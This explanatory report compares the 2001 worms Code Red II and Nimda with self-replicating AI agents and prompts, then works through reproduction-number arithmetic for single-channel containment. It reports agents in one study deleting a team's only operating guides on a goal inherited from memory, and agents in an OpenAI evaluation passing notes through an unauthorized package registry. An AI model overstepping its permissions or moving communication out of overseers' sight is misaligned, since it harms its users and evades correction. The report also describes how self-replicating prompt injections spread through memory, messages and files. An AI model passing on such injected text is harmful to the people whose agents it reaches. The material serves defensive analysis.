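# Multi-vector computer worms as a guide to how self-replicating AI agents would spread, and whether closing one channel would contain them

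## Worms, self-replicating agents and the channels they use

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone carrying it. Security writers often cite two worms of 2001, Code Red II and Nimda, as evidence that closing only one route of spread fails against malware that has several. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model acts through other software, for example by sending email, fetching web pages or editing files. It often keeps notes from one session to the next. Text can pass from one agent to another through any of these channels, and some text leads an agent to pass it on again. The question is whether a defender who closes one channel, for example by wiping agents' memories or filtering their messages, should expect the text to keep spreading through another, as the worms did.

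The question is now practical because such agents are common and in contact with one another. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw, an open-source platform on which people run their own agents. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active instances in April 2026 and works with over 50 messaging platforms. Its agents also post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Consumer products such as Meta's Muse also run all the time, keep memories, and read and write files for their users. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, an internal system it uses to look for attacks, had found prompts that copied themselves among agents in simulation. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agents put the prompts into their own emails and files, and that OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulated tools.

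### Terms from the study of worms

In *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, Weaver, Paxson and colleagues (2003) defined a worm as a program that spreads itself across a network by exploiting flaws in security or policy. They distinguished worms from viruses, which attach to files and need a user to act before they spread. They conceded that the line is blurred, since some worms could hide in ordinary user activity and travel with it. Agents fall largely into this blurred area, because many read and write only when a user gives them a task.

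A channel, or vector, is a route by which an infection passes from one host to another. For the worms of 2001, the hosts were computers, and the channels included email and flaws in web server software. Single-channel containment means closing or filtering one route and leaving the others open. For example, a company might strip attachments from incoming email but leave its web servers unpatched.

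In epidemiology, the reproduction number, R, is the average number of new infections that each infected host causes early in an outbreak, while nearly every host it meets is still healthy. If R is 2, one infected host leads to two more, then four, then eight, but if R is one half, a hundred infected hosts lead to fifty, then twenty-five, and the outbreak dies away. A defence can therefore contain an outbreak by bringing R below 1, even if it doesn't stop every copy. Closing one channel is enough if spread through the remaining channels keeps R below 1.

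Weaver and colleagues wrote that a defence that blocks one method of finding targets can stop an entire class of worms. But they added that some of the most successful worms combined several methods, and so got past defences aimed at only one method, however good those defences were.

### Three meanings of "self-replicating AI agent"

Writers use the phrase for three different things, which differ in what gets copied and in where the copy lives.

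A *self-replicating prompt* is text that leads an AI agent to carry out an instruction and to pass the same text on to other agents. Only the text is copied, and the host agent, which somebody else usually runs, keeps the same model and software. Examples include Morris II, a demonstration against AI email assistants, and the prompts that GPT-Red found. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) points out that, unlike ordinary worms, these prompts can spread without corrupting memory, injecting code or exploiting a bug in a network protocol. An agent becomes infected by reading the text as part of its normal work.

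A *self-replicating agent* installs a working copy of itself, including its model and supporting software, on another machine. Its host is a computer, as it was for the worms of 2001. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built one and ran it on an isolated network, as they report in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026). They distinguish it from self-replicating prompts, which spread through AI applications and use the language model as a target or an environment. In their worm, the model plans the attack on each new machine.

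Such an agent needs hosts that can run a model, or at least reach another infected machine that can. The hardware need not be expensive. Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested small models at Anthropic and reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that a model with 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. They judged that small models may be months away from replicating on devices such as smart ovens and cheap Android television boxes, though perhaps slowly, with the number of copies doubling over days. The copy could bring the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or download them from a public site.

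An *inherited goal* is one that an agent records in memory or a file and that a later agent takes up. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) studied this case, which involves no outside attacker, in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*. In one of their scenarios, an agent decides that a team's wiki folder is a security risk and should be deleted. It has no tool for deleting files in its current session, so it writes the goal into its memory. A later agent, which has ordinary instructions, an unrelated task and the ability to delete files, reads the note and destroys the team's only copy of its operating guides. The researchers gave the first agent its goal in its prompt, so the scenario shows how a goal could pass between agents but not how often agents would form one unprompted.

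In this last case, the first agent passes on an aim, in whatever words it chose. The host is a later session, which may run on the same model or a newer one. Das and colleagues stress that passing the goal on is only a means to achieving it, whereas a self-replicating prompt is partly meant to spread itself. This makes R an awkward measure for inherited goals. A single note can reach every later session that loads it, even if none of those sessions writes it down again.

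### Why agents confuse instructions with data

A language model works from a context window, which is the text it is given at a particular moment. The software around the model fills this window with the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, notes from memory, and whatever the agent has fetched or received, such as web pages, emails and files. The model processes all of this as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates new tokens one at a time. Its output includes answers for the user and commands to tools. Zhang and colleagues note that every token in the window can influence the output, wherever it came from.

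Older software had a similar weakness, which engineers largely fixed. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares agents with databases. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms, and badly written sites ran them. Engineers prevented this by submitting queries in a way that stops the database from treating a visitor's entry as a command. The same fix doesn't work for a language model, because the model doesn't separate commands from data and only predicts what text comes next. In the post's example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. The model may comply. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, meaning that the instruction arrives inside material the agent was only supposed to read.

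The telephone network once had the same fault. Voices and control signals shared a channel, so callers could whistle control tones down the line. According to Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), this was fixed by a new signalling system, standard by the 1980s, that put the two on separate channels. Language models have had no such redesign. Developers can mark untrusted text with labels and warnings, but the labels are more text in the same window. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls them useful practice that falls short of a hard security boundary. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same mathematical space, unless the architecture enforces a separation.

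Another difficulty, which better engineering alone would not remove, is that users often want an agent to act on instructions it finds in what it reads. If a manager's email asks for the meeting to start at three, a good assistant moves the meeting. A rule against obeying anything marked as data would make the assistant useless for much of its work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes that a workable policy has to detect new instructions inside the data and then determine which ones the agent should follow. The paper lists this as an open research problem and describes most current methods as best-effort.

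Training helps. OpenAI trains its models to rank trusted instructions above untrusted ones, though it calls robustness to these attacks a "hard, open problem". According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported on 7 October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness against direct injection but 97.13% against indirect injection. If the second score is the share of attempts that failed, about one in 35 indirect attempts succeeded.

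Whether that is good enough depends on what the defender fears. For a bank worried about a single theft, one success in 35 is alarming. But a self-replicating prompt has to succeed again at every hop from one agent to the next. At that rate, an infected agent that reaches only a few others would usually infect none of them, though one that writes to hundreds might still infect several. The impossibility proof rules out only a perfect filter, so an imperfect one might still hold R below 1.

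### How text gets from one agent to another

Suppose Priya, Tom and Marta work in the same office, and each has an assistant with its own private memory. Priya's assistant writes up a meeting and saves the note in the team folder. The note ends with a request that future agendas open with a reminder to book rooms by Thursday, and that each new agenda keep the reminder. Tom asks his assistant to read the note, and it stores the request in its memory. A week later, Tom asks for an agenda for another meeting. His assistant loads its memory, puts the reminder at the top and emails the agenda to Marta, whose assistant reads it and stores the same request. Nobody forwarded Priya's note, and her assistant never contacted Marta's. The reminder is harmless and even useful, but an unwanted instruction could spread the same way.

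*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) examines hand-offs of this kind between assistants linked only by the documents their users exchange. An infection continues only if an assistant retains the text in memory and later reproduces it in a new document, and another assistant reads that document and does the same.

**Persistent memory** is the set of notes an agent keeps between sessions. In the setting Das and colleagues describe, the software loads these notes into the agent's context at the start of every session, so something the agent read on Monday can affect an unrelated task on Friday. A private memory carries text into later sessions but not to anyone else's agent, while a memory that several agents share also carries text between them.

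**Tool calls** are actions that an agent takes through outside software. Fetching a web page brings text into the agent's context, and sending an email or editing a document puts text where another agent may find it. Zhang and colleagues report that OpenClaw, by default, carries out the tool calls a model outputs without a second check.

**Messages** go directly from one agent to another, or to a group, by email, chat or forum. Agents on these channels routinely act on what their peers write without distinguishing it from their owners' instructions.

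**Shared files** can link agents that have no direct contact. One agent writes a document, a piece of code or a settings file, and another opens it later, perhaps while working for a different person.

These channels overlap, which complicates any count of how many a defender has closed. An agent normally sends a message or edits a file by making a tool call, so a strict limit on tool calls also restricts messages and file edits. Agents can also use channels that nobody designed as such, so a defender's list can be incomplete from the start. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, agents in separate test runs left notes in an internal package registry, a store from which programs download software components, and later agents read the notes and built on them. OpenAI wrote in its account of the incident that the models "communicated through unauthorized channels".

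### The same channels in the vocabulary of worms

Most of these routes have a counterpart in the taxonomy of Weaver and colleagues. An agent that writes to its user's contacts spreads text the way an email worm did, taking its next targets from an address list on the infected host. Such traffic is hard to spot because each host contacts only a few others, whose addresses it already had. Tom's agenda resembles what Weaver and colleagues call an embedded worm, which adds itself to normal messages and spreads only as fast as people send them. Persistent memory corresponds to delayed activation. Some worms wrote themselves to disk and lay idle until the user next logged in or restarted the machine.

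A shared store that many agents read resembles broadcast, which the taxonomy calls one-to-many distribution. It can reach many hosts from one place, but defenders can end the distribution by removing the source. When every infected host passes on its own copies, there is no single source to remove.

Some worms scan, trying network addresses one after another until they find a vulnerable machine. A self-replicating prompt has no close equivalent to scanning, because it reaches only the agents that read what an infected agent writes. An agent that installs itself on new machines, however, can scan as the old worms did.

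People who compare agents with worms hold three main views. One is that agents will spread as multi-channel worms did, so closing one channel will still let the infection spread through the others. Another is that agents will be harder to contain than any worm, because an agent that finds one route closed can work out a new one. The third is that agents will spread less readily than worms, because models garble or refuse to copy much of what they would have to pass on, and because every channel leads into a model's context, where a defender may be able to stop the infection.

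## What Code Red II and Nimda did in 2001

The view that AI agents will spread through several channels, as some worms did, rests on the record of 2001. Of the two worms usually cited, only Nimda supports it, because it had five ways of reaching a new machine. Code Red II had one, a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, which a single patch closed. It differed from its predecessor, Code Red I, in where it looked for machines to infect and what it left on them.

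### Code Red I and Code Red II

Both worms attacked Internet Information Services (IIS), Microsoft's program for serving web pages. The security firm eEye published a flaw in IIS on 18 June 2001, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The first version of Code Red I, which used this flaw, appeared on 12 July. It spread slowly because every copy worked through the same lists of addresses and mostly reached machines that other copies had already tried. A version released on 19 July gave each copy different addresses to try. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and Brown of the Internet measurement group CAIDA, reports that this version infected more than 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours, at a peak rate of over 2,000 a minute. They counted a machine as infected when it sent at least two connection requests to computers that didn't exist.

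Many of the victims were ordinary office PCs. The number of infected machines rose at about eight each morning and fell later in the day. Moore and colleagues suspected that people were switching their PCs off when they left work and didn't know the machines ran a web server, which would have made those users unlikely to patch it.

Code Red I's author had programmed it to stop spreading on the 20th of each month. According to Paxson (2005), in *Addressing the Threat of Internet Worms*, a few machines with wrong clocks kept spreading it, and the worm broke out again on 1 August. Moore and colleagues had been testing a daily sample of the machines infected in July. Despite heavy news coverage, owners patched slowly until the worm returned. The patched share then rose from 32% to 64%, which left more than a third of these previously infected machines without the patch.

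Code Red II appeared on 4 August. Russell, Maiffret and Permeh (2001) reported the same day in *CodeRedII* that it used the same flaw as Code Red I but was not a variant of it. The worm was called Code Red II because its author had put that name in the code, and CAIDA confirms that the two worms shared almost none of their programming. After infecting a server, Code Red II installed a back door, a hidden way for outsiders to run commands on the machine. It then stayed idle for a day, restarted the machine and began looking for others to infect. Restarting a machine removed Code Red I, which existed only in memory, but did not remove Code Red II.

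Code Red I had probed random addresses across the whole Internet. Code Red II sent only about one probe in eight to a random address and the rest to addresses numerically close to the infected machine's, a technique called localized scanning. Computers with similar addresses often belong to the same organisation and run the same software, so a vulnerable machine is likely to have vulnerable neighbours. If one machine on a private network caught the worm, most of its probes could go to computers that outsiders could not reach. Fulton (2001), who dealt with the worm on a network in Auckland, described a "mild disaster" in which a single infected machine passed Code Red II to others on the internal network. The machine had received the patch in July. Since the worm had no other way in, the patch had presumably failed or been undone.

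Localized scanning changed which machines Code Red II tried but not how it got into them, so a properly patched server was as safe from an infected machine nearby as from a distant one. This is partly why people remember the worm as more versatile than it was. Moore and colleagues expected no rise in the number of machines probing their network after Code Red II appeared, because it infected the same population as the earlier Code Red worm, and they saw none. However, their monitors did not cover private networks, where localized scanning would have made the most difference.

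### Nimda's five routes

Nimda appeared in the United States on the morning of Tuesday 18 September 2001. PBS NewsHour's *Computer Worm Infects Internet* (2001) reported that it reached Asia overnight and that thousands of European businesses opened on Wednesday with infected systems. eWeek's *Latest Worm Nimda Spreads Via Many Paths* (2001) reported that many observers at first thought they were seeing two outbreaks, an email virus and a separate worm like Code Red.

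The CERT Coordination Center, a team at Carnegie Mellon University that handles Internet security emergencies, issued a warning on the first day of the Nimda outbreak. Its *CERT Advisory CA-2001-26 Nimda Worm* (2001) lists five routes by which the worm spread and the direction of each.

| Route | From | To | What the worm needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Desktop | Desktop | A vulnerable mail program displaying the message, or a user opening the attachment |
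| Open network shares | Desktop | Desktop | A user opening or previewing an infected file in a shared folder |
| Infected web pages | Web server | Desktop | A user visiting the page with a vulnerable browser |
| Web server flaw | Desktop | Web server | A server without the patch |
| Back doors | Desktop | Web server | A back door left by Code Red II or by another worm, sadmind/IIS |

Some accounts from that week give four routes because they group the two attacks on servers together.

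The directions matter because a worm keeps spreading only if each infection can lead to another of the same kind. Email and network shares both carried the worm from desktop to desktop, so either could in principle have sustained an outbreak alone. Routes that can each carry an infection from host to host without the others are parallel channels. The attacks on web servers could not sustain an outbreak alone. In CERT/CC's account, infected desktops scanned for servers to attack, and an infected server passed the worm back to desktops through its web pages or through files in shared folders. If defenders had closed every route from servers to desktops, infected servers could not have spread the worm further. Routes that an infection must use one after another are serial channels, and closing any one of them breaks the cycle.

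That division depends on which machines did the scanning. An early report in SANS's *NewsBites* (2001), a bulletin from a security training organisation, attributed the scanning to any infected system. If infected servers also scanned for other servers, the server flaw could have sustained an outbreak without any desktops, as it had for Code Red.

The figures from 2001 do not separate Nimda's infections by route, so they do not show whether email or network shares alone would have kept its reproduction number above 1.

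### How far each worm spread

*Information Technology--Essential Yet Vulnerable* (House Committee on Government Reform, 2002), the record of a hearing held a week after the Nimda outbreak, includes a timeline from Richard Pethia, director of the CERT centres. The first reports of scanning came between 8:30 and 9 a.m. Within an hour, many organisations said that the traffic had paralysed them, and by mid-afternoon Nimda had infected over 100,000 machines. SANS received reports of more than 86,000 addresses sending web probes that day. eWeek reported that by late that week the antivirus company Trend Micro put the total at about 180,000 machines.

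Counts kept over several months by the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California allow a rough comparison of the worms. The laboratory confirmed attacks from 139,000 remote hosts with Code Red I, 125,000 with Code Red II and 63,000 with Nimda. About 20,000 of these hosts had two of the worms, and 1,000 had all three. The figure for Nimda is probably too low, because the laboratory could recognise an infected host only when that host launched a web attack. It would have missed a desktop that spread Nimda by email or shared folders but whose web probes never reached Berkeley.

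Address counts are also an unreliable measure of how many computers each of the three worms infected. Moore and colleagues saw two million addresses spreading Code Red I during two weeks in August, but never more than about 143,000 in any ten minutes. Internet providers often gave a computer a new address when it reconnected, so one infected machine could be counted many times. Computers in an office could also share one public address and be counted as a single host.

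Even allowing generously for these errors, Nimda's extra channels do not appear to have made it the largest outbreak. Code Red I, with one channel, infected about twice as many machines in a day as Trend Micro estimated for Nimda after several days. The extra channels gave Nimda access to different machines. Pethia called it the first worm or virus his team had seen that attacked both servers and desktops.

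### What each defence stopped

The server patch stopped both Code Red worms wherever owners installed it properly. Netcraft, a British company that surveys web servers, also tested the security of a few hundred sites each month. Netcraft (2001) reported that among secure sites running IIS, the share vulnerable to Code Red fell from 34.71% in July to 2% in August. Netcraft was testing these sites for the first time, so they may not represent web servers in general.

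Patching a server did less against Nimda. Microsoft's cumulative patch for IIS closed the flaws that Nimda attacked, but SANS warned that it did not remove back doors left by earlier worms. Netcraft found that about 12% of the IIS sites it tested in August had both the right patches and a working back door. Nimda could still enter these servers because their owners had patched the flaw only after Code Red II had used it to install the back door. Server patches also did not protect the desktops that Nimda reached by email or through the browser.

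Some owners went further and removed their servers from public view. Smith (2001), citing Netcraft's September survey, reported that at least 150,000 IIS sites on 80,000 addresses had disappeared from the Internet after Code Red. Only about 2,000 of those addresses had switched to a competing web server. In most cases, the owners seemed to have taken the sites down or blocked outside access.

A firewall controls which connections enter or leave a network. CERT/CC added advice for network administrators to its advisory on 21 September, and the version published on 25 September (CERT/CC, 2001) recommends blocking web connections from outside to every machine not meant to serve the public. Such blocking protected the forgotten web servers on office PCs from infected machines outside the network. It could not protect a company's public website, which has to accept connections from strangers,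 and it had no effect on email or employees' browsing.

CERT/CC also advised blocking a file-transfer service that Nimda used to copy itself onto a server after breaking in. The worm used this service whether it entered through a flaw or a back door, so one filter at the edge of a network could block both routes across that edge. The filter could not stop the worm from spreading between machines on the same side of it.

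Mail filters of the time mostly compared messages with signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware, so someone had to catch and analyse a new worm before a filter could recognise it. Pethia told the House Committee on Government Reform that analysts obtained Nimda's code quickly but needed several hours to work out what it did. Antivirus companies began releasing detection software by mid-afternoon, about the time the count passed 100,000 machines. An updated filter could then stop further copies arriving by email, but copies already inside could still spread through shared folders and web servers.

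Closing network shares, or protecting them with passwords, stopped Nimda from copying itself into folders on other machines. But SANS reported that the worm turned on file sharing on the machines it infected and gave the guest account administrator privileges. Nimda could therefore infect a desktop through email or the browser and reopen a channel that the owner had closed.

A browser update protected desktops from Nimda on two routes, email and infected web pages, because both exploited the same flaw in Internet Explorer. The flaw made the computer run an attached program without asking the user. Many mail programs had it too, because they used Internet Explorer to display messages. Users could still open the attachment by hand, though, and the update did not protect web servers. CERT/CC also suggested turning off JavaScript, the scripting language that the infected pages relied on, until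 users had applied the patches.

A company that filtered its email, patched its servers and closed its shares could still have lost a desktop to Nimda if one employee with an old browser visited an infected site. Closing one channel therefore could not contain Nimda, but the worm did not get past the available defences taken together. Experts told eWeek at the time that fixes for the weaknesses it exploited had existed for months. The worm spread where people had applied only some of them.

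### How email carried Nimda past firewalls

Many firewalls let email through unexamined and relied on mail servers to remove anything harmful. During the first hours of the outbreak, mail servers had no signature for Nimda, so the worm could pass by email through a firewall that blocked every web attack from outside.

Suppose a company's firewall prevents outsiders from connecting to its internal machines. On 18 September, an employee clicks on an unfamiliar message, and her mail program runs the attachment, which installs Nimda on a desktop behind the firewall. The worm emails itself to colleagues in her address book, copies itself into the shared folders she can write to, and probes for web servers. Only about a quarter of Nimda's probes went to random addresses, and the rest favoured addresses near the infected machine, much as Code Red II's had. One probe finds the staff website's server,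 which nobody patched because outsiders couldn't reach it. Colleagues who open the site with old browsers then catch the worm from its pages.

In this example, only the email had to cross the firewall. The other channels spread the worm inside, where there was little to stop them. An effective mail filter would have kept the worm out that morning, and the weaknesses inside would not have mattered until someone browsed an infected site or brought in an infected laptop. Nimda's channels together could infect more machines than they could have separately, because each could get past a barrier that stopped another.

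### Clean-up and persistence

The worst of the Nimda outbreak was short. Pethia testified that reports of heavy activity continued through 19 September and fell sharply on the 20th. By the end of the week, most security companies thought the spread had levelled off. eWeek's *Nasty Nimda Nicks the Net* (2001) reported that the worm was still moving through corporate networks, although rapid response was ending many local outbreaks.

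Cleaning up was slow because Nimda copied itself throughout a machine's folders and into ordinary programs. SANS recommended disconnecting the machine, erasing the disk, reinstalling the software, applying the patches and only then reconnecting it. Other advisers thought antivirus software could clean a desktop but servers needed rebuilding. One consultant told eWeek that rebuilding took about two hours per server.

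Updating antivirus software, patching and disconnecting machines all contributed to the decline, but contemporary accounts do not separate their effects. Nimda may also have begun to run out of easy targets, as Code Red I had within a day of its release. It is therefore unclear whether one well-chosen measure, such as immediately updating the browser on every desktop, would have been enough.

A low level of infection then continued for years. *A Snapshot of Global Internet Worm Activity* (Song, 2001) reported on 13 November that the network security company Arbor Networks was still seeing roughly five billion Nimda infection attempts a day. Uncleaned machines also tried to send new batches of infected email every ten days. In May 2002, IT World Canada's *Nimda, Code Red still crawling, threatening the Net* reported that Arbor found Nimda infections fairly level. SecurityFocus, another security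 company, had seen a small increase in worm activity, while a third, TruSecure, had seen a slight fall. Both blamed new machines connected to the Internet without patches.

Code Red I spread through only one channel but lasted as long as Nimda, so Nimda's many channels don't by themselves explain its long life. The Berkeley laboratory's later counts, which Paxson presented in 2005, show both worms as endemic, meaning that they kept circulating at a low level. A patch for Code Red I's only channel existed before the worm did, but too many machines still lacked it.

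Code Red II's author had programmed it to die on 1 October 2001, so its disappearance that autumn does not show that defenders contained it by closing its one way in. By the following spring, however, Arbor was seeing a growing number of machines infected with the worm, and its researchers could not explain why.

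## When closing one channel stops a spread

Epidemiologists have worked out when closing one route stops a disease that spreads by several, such as cholera, and the same arithmetic applies to worms. Fairly small differences in the numbers can determine whether closing one channel stops the spread or does almost nothing.

### From a growth curve to a threshold

Code Red I had one channel and probed addresses at random, so a simple model describes it well. Staniford (2001), in *CRv2 August 1st dynamics*, fitted the same model to the outbreak of July 2001 and to the worm's return on 1 August. It is the logistic equation, which epidemiologists have long used for diseases:

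da/dt = K a (1 − a)

Here *a* is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, *t* is the time in hours, and da/dt is the speed at which the infected share grows. *K* is the number of machines that one infected machine finds and infects per hour while nearly all vulnerable machines are still uninfected. Early on, 1 − a is close to 1, so growth is exponential. Later, more probes reach machines that already have the worm, so growth slows and *a* levels off near 1.

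Staniford estimated K at about 1.8 in July and about 0.7 on 1 August. For a worm that probes at random, K is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, so he concluded that a little less than half of them remained. At these rates, the number of infected machines would at first have doubled every 23 minutes in July and about every hour in August. Patching had slowed the worm but not stopped it, and by the evening of 1 August it had, in Staniford's words, "pretty much saturated". CAIDA's *coderedv2 analysis* found that its own July counts fitted the model reasonably well until near the peak, then departed from it, partly because the worm was programmed to stop at a set time and partly because people were repairing or disconnecting machines.

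The logistic equation leaves out repairs of this kind. Without them, any K above zero eventually infects every vulnerable machine, so a worm in the model can slow down but never die out. Adding clean-up produces a threshold. If a machine stays infected for D hours on average, it infects K × D others early in the outbreak. This product is the reproduction number, R, and the threshold is R = 1. *Reproduction numbers of infectious disease models* (van den Driessche, 2017) gives a textbook derivation of the same form, multiplying the transmission rate by the average time a patient stays infectious. To hold R at 1, owners would have had to clean their machines within an average of 33 minutes in July, or 86 minutes in August.

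R therefore describes an infection in a particular setting. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes this point about AI agents, whose R has to be estimated separately for each deployment.

### Parallel channels

Suppose a worm spreads by email and through shared folders, and each channel reaches different victims. If an infected machine infects an average of 0.8 others by email and 0.7 through folders, R is 1.5 and the worm spreads. Closing email completely lowers R to 0.7, and closing the folders instead lowers it to 0.8. Both values are below 1, so either measure ends the outbreak.

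If the contributions are 1.4 and 1.2, R is 2.6, and closing either channel still leaves R above 1. When one channel is strong and the other weak, stopping the spread depends on which one the defender closes.

| Email | Shared folders | R | R with email closed | R with folders closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

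Filters are rarely perfect, so a defender also needs to know how much of a channel to block. In the first case, blocking a share *p* of the email infections leaves 0.8 × (1 − p) + 0.7, which is below 1 if p is more than 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. Blocking folder infections alone would require a share of more than 71%. In the second case, blocking email alone cannot work, because the required share would be more than 1.6 ÷ 1.4, or 114%. A measure that acted on both channels at once could still succeed there if it blocked just over 61.5% of all infections, compared with just over a third in the first case.

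Cholera spreads through contaminated water and directly from person to person. Using published estimates for a 2006 outbreak in Angola, Van den Driessche calculated that water contributed 4.84 to R and direct contact 1.05, for a total of 5.89. Supplying everyone with clean water would have removed more than four-fifths of the transmission but still left R slightly above 1. If the figure for direct contact were a few percent too high, clean water alone would have brought R below 1, so a health department cannot use estimates this close to the threshold to determine whether one measure would be enough.

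Adding the channels' contributions to R is correct only if the channels reach different victims. In many offices, the people in an employee's address book also open her shared folders. If a colleague would have caught the worm from a folder anyway, blocking the email to him doesn't prevent his infection. With this overlap, the R of the two channels together is less than the sum of the R each would have alone, so closing one channel lowers R by less than the R it would have alone.

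### Serial channels

Suppose a worm spreads only from clients (the computers people work on) to servers and from servers to clients. Each infected client infects 3 servers, and each infected server infects 2 clients. Epidemiologists put such numbers in a next-generation matrix, which lists how many hosts of each type one infected host of each type infects.

| | Caused by one infected client | Caused by one infected server |
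|---|---|---|
| New infected clients | 0 | 2 |
| New infected servers | 3 | 0 |

R is the largest eigenvalue of this matrix, the factor by which the infection multiplies per step once it has settled into a steady pattern. Here one client infects 3 servers, which infect 6 clients. That is sixfold growth in two steps, so R is the square root of 6, about 2.45. Some writers leave out the square root and report 6, as van den Driessche notes of models of mosquito-borne disease. Both versions have a threshold of 1, but comparing published figures requires knowing which version each one uses.

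If a defender protects every server, the 3 becomes 0. Infected clients then can't pass the worm on, and R drops to 0. Protecting every client from infected servers has the same effect. A worm with serial channels is thus easier to contain than you might expect from its R, provided the defender can close one link completely.

A defender who only partly blocks one link must block more than five-sixths (83%) of the infections on it to cut the six clients infected per cycle to fewer than one. The usual rule for a measure that protects everyone is to block a share of 1 − 1/R, which is only 59% here. Blocking 59% on one link would still let each infected client lead to about 2.4 new ones. To stop the spread with a share that low, the defender would have to block slightly more than 59% on both links.

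Nimda combined the two arrangements, spreading among desktops by email and also from desktops to servers and back. Suppose that in the example each client also infects 0.5 other clients by email. Email alone cannot sustain the worm, so completely closing either server link still stops it, but a partial measure must now block 92% of infections over that link instead of 83%. If each client instead infects 1.2 others by email, the worm can keep spreading among clients by email alone, and no measure applied only to the servers will stop it.

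### The target reproduction number

Shuai, Heesterbeek and van den Driessche (2013), in *Extending the type reproduction number to infectious disease control*, turned this reasoning into a general test. Health authorities can often act on only some routes of transmission, for example by keeping children away from contaminated water. The test first sets those routes to zero in the next-generation matrix and calculates R for what remains. If R is above 1, the infection can persist without the targeted routes, so controlling them alone cannot eliminate it.

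If the result is below 1, the authority can calculate a *target reproduction number*, T, and end the outbreak by blocking more than 1 − 1/T of the infections on the targeted routes. For one of several parallel channels, T is that channel's contribution divided by 1 minus the R of all the others. In the first email example, T is 0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.7), or about 2.67, and 1 − 1/2.67 gives the same 62.5% as before. One infected machine starts a chain through shared folders that averages 3.33 machines, including itself (1 + 0.7 + 0.49 and so on), and each of these infects 0.8 others by email. T is therefore the average number of email infections caused by one machine and the machines its infection reaches through folders alone.

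For any number of host types and routes, van den Driessche gives the formula as

T = ρ(K_S (I − K + K_S)⁻¹)

In this formula, K is the whole next-generation matrix, not the growth rate in Staniford's model. K_S is the same matrix with every entry outside the targeted routes set to zero, I is the identity matrix, and ρ is the largest absolute value among a matrix's eigenvalues. Shuai and colleagues also proved that, for an infection that would otherwise spread, targeting more routes lowers the share that has to be blocked. This is why the defender in the first email example had to block 62.5% of one channel but only a third of both.

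*Structure of epidemic models* states that if an infection can reproduce within one of two groups, no intervention restricted to the other will control it.

A defender who estimates R from averages can easily get it wrong, because some hosts have far more contacts than others. If nine people in ten have one contact each and the tenth has eleven, the average is 2, but someone reached through a contact has 6.5 on average, because well-connected people are much more likely to be reached. *Heterogeneity in network structure switches the dominant transmission mode of infectious diseases* allows for this in a model of a disease spread by both casual and sexual contact. It counts the people infected by each route separately, since those infected sexually tend to have more partners to infect in turn. According to van den Driessche, R on such uneven networks is lower than the sum of the two routes'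 contributions. *Modeling Epidemics on Multiplex Networks* (2025), which simulates outbreaks over several layers of contacts, measures R by counting how many people the second generation of cases infects, because the first cases are a random sample of the population and don't reflect who actually catches the disease.

### When no channel is enough alone

In the medical examples, each route adds something to R, but two routes can also depend on each other when hosts live in groups. Suppose a worm spreads easily inside an office but rarely jumps between offices. It infects all five computers in any office it enters, and each of them infects an average of 0.5 computers in other offices. Each infected office therefore infects about 2.5 others, and the worm spreads widely. Blocking the spread inside offices would make the outbreak fade, because each infected computer would infect only 0.5 others,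 and blocking the jumps would confine the worm to the first office.

In *Optimizing Hybrid Spreading in Metapopulations*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2015) call an epidemic *critically hybrid* if no single way of spreading would cause an outbreak alone but a mixture does. They simulated 500 groups of 100 hosts each. Neither spreading only within groups nor spreading only across the whole population caused a significant outbreak, but combining the two infected up to about a third of all hosts. For an infection to take off in such a population, each infected group has to infect more than one other group on average. An ordinary R above 1, which counts infections between individual hosts, doesn't guarantee this, because an infection may spread through one group, such as an office, and run out of hosts before it reaches another.

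In a *non-critically* hybrid epidemic, at least one way of spreading is enough to cause an epidemic on its own. If such a worm can make only a fixed number of attempts per minute, adding a weaker method takes attempts away from the stronger one and makes the worm less infectious. Channels such as email and web browsing need not compete for attempts, so the result applies mainly to worms that divide their probes among different sets of addresses.

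In a critically hybrid epidemic, no channel can sustain the outbreak alone. If there are only two channels, fully closing either one stops the spread, so a hybrid epidemic can sometimes be contained by closing one channel. With three or more, the defender may have to close several. For example, three parallel channels that each contribute 0.6 to R give a total of 1.8, and closing one leaves 1.2, which is still enough for the outbreak to grow.

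### Conficker

The main example of a critically hybrid epidemic among real worms is Conficker, which appeared on 21 November 2008 and infected millions of computers within days. In *Hybrid Epidemics*, Zhang, Zhou and Chain (2015) studied its first day using records from CAIDA's network telescope, which monitors about one in 256 of all Internet addresses. Nobody uses the monitored addresses, so traffic sent to them usually comes from a worm or some other fault. To remove background noise, they discarded any source that had contacted the telescope on two earlier days that month.

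The researchers counted 430,135 infected addresses in 92,267 subnets, which are blocks of 256 consecutive addresses. Conficker looked for victims by probing random addresses across the Internet, addresses in its own subnet and addresses in ten neighbouring subnets. The researchers credited each new infection to the nearest possible source. They counted it as local if the subnet already had an infected machine, as a neighbourhood infection if only a neighbouring subnet had one, and otherwise as the result of random probing.

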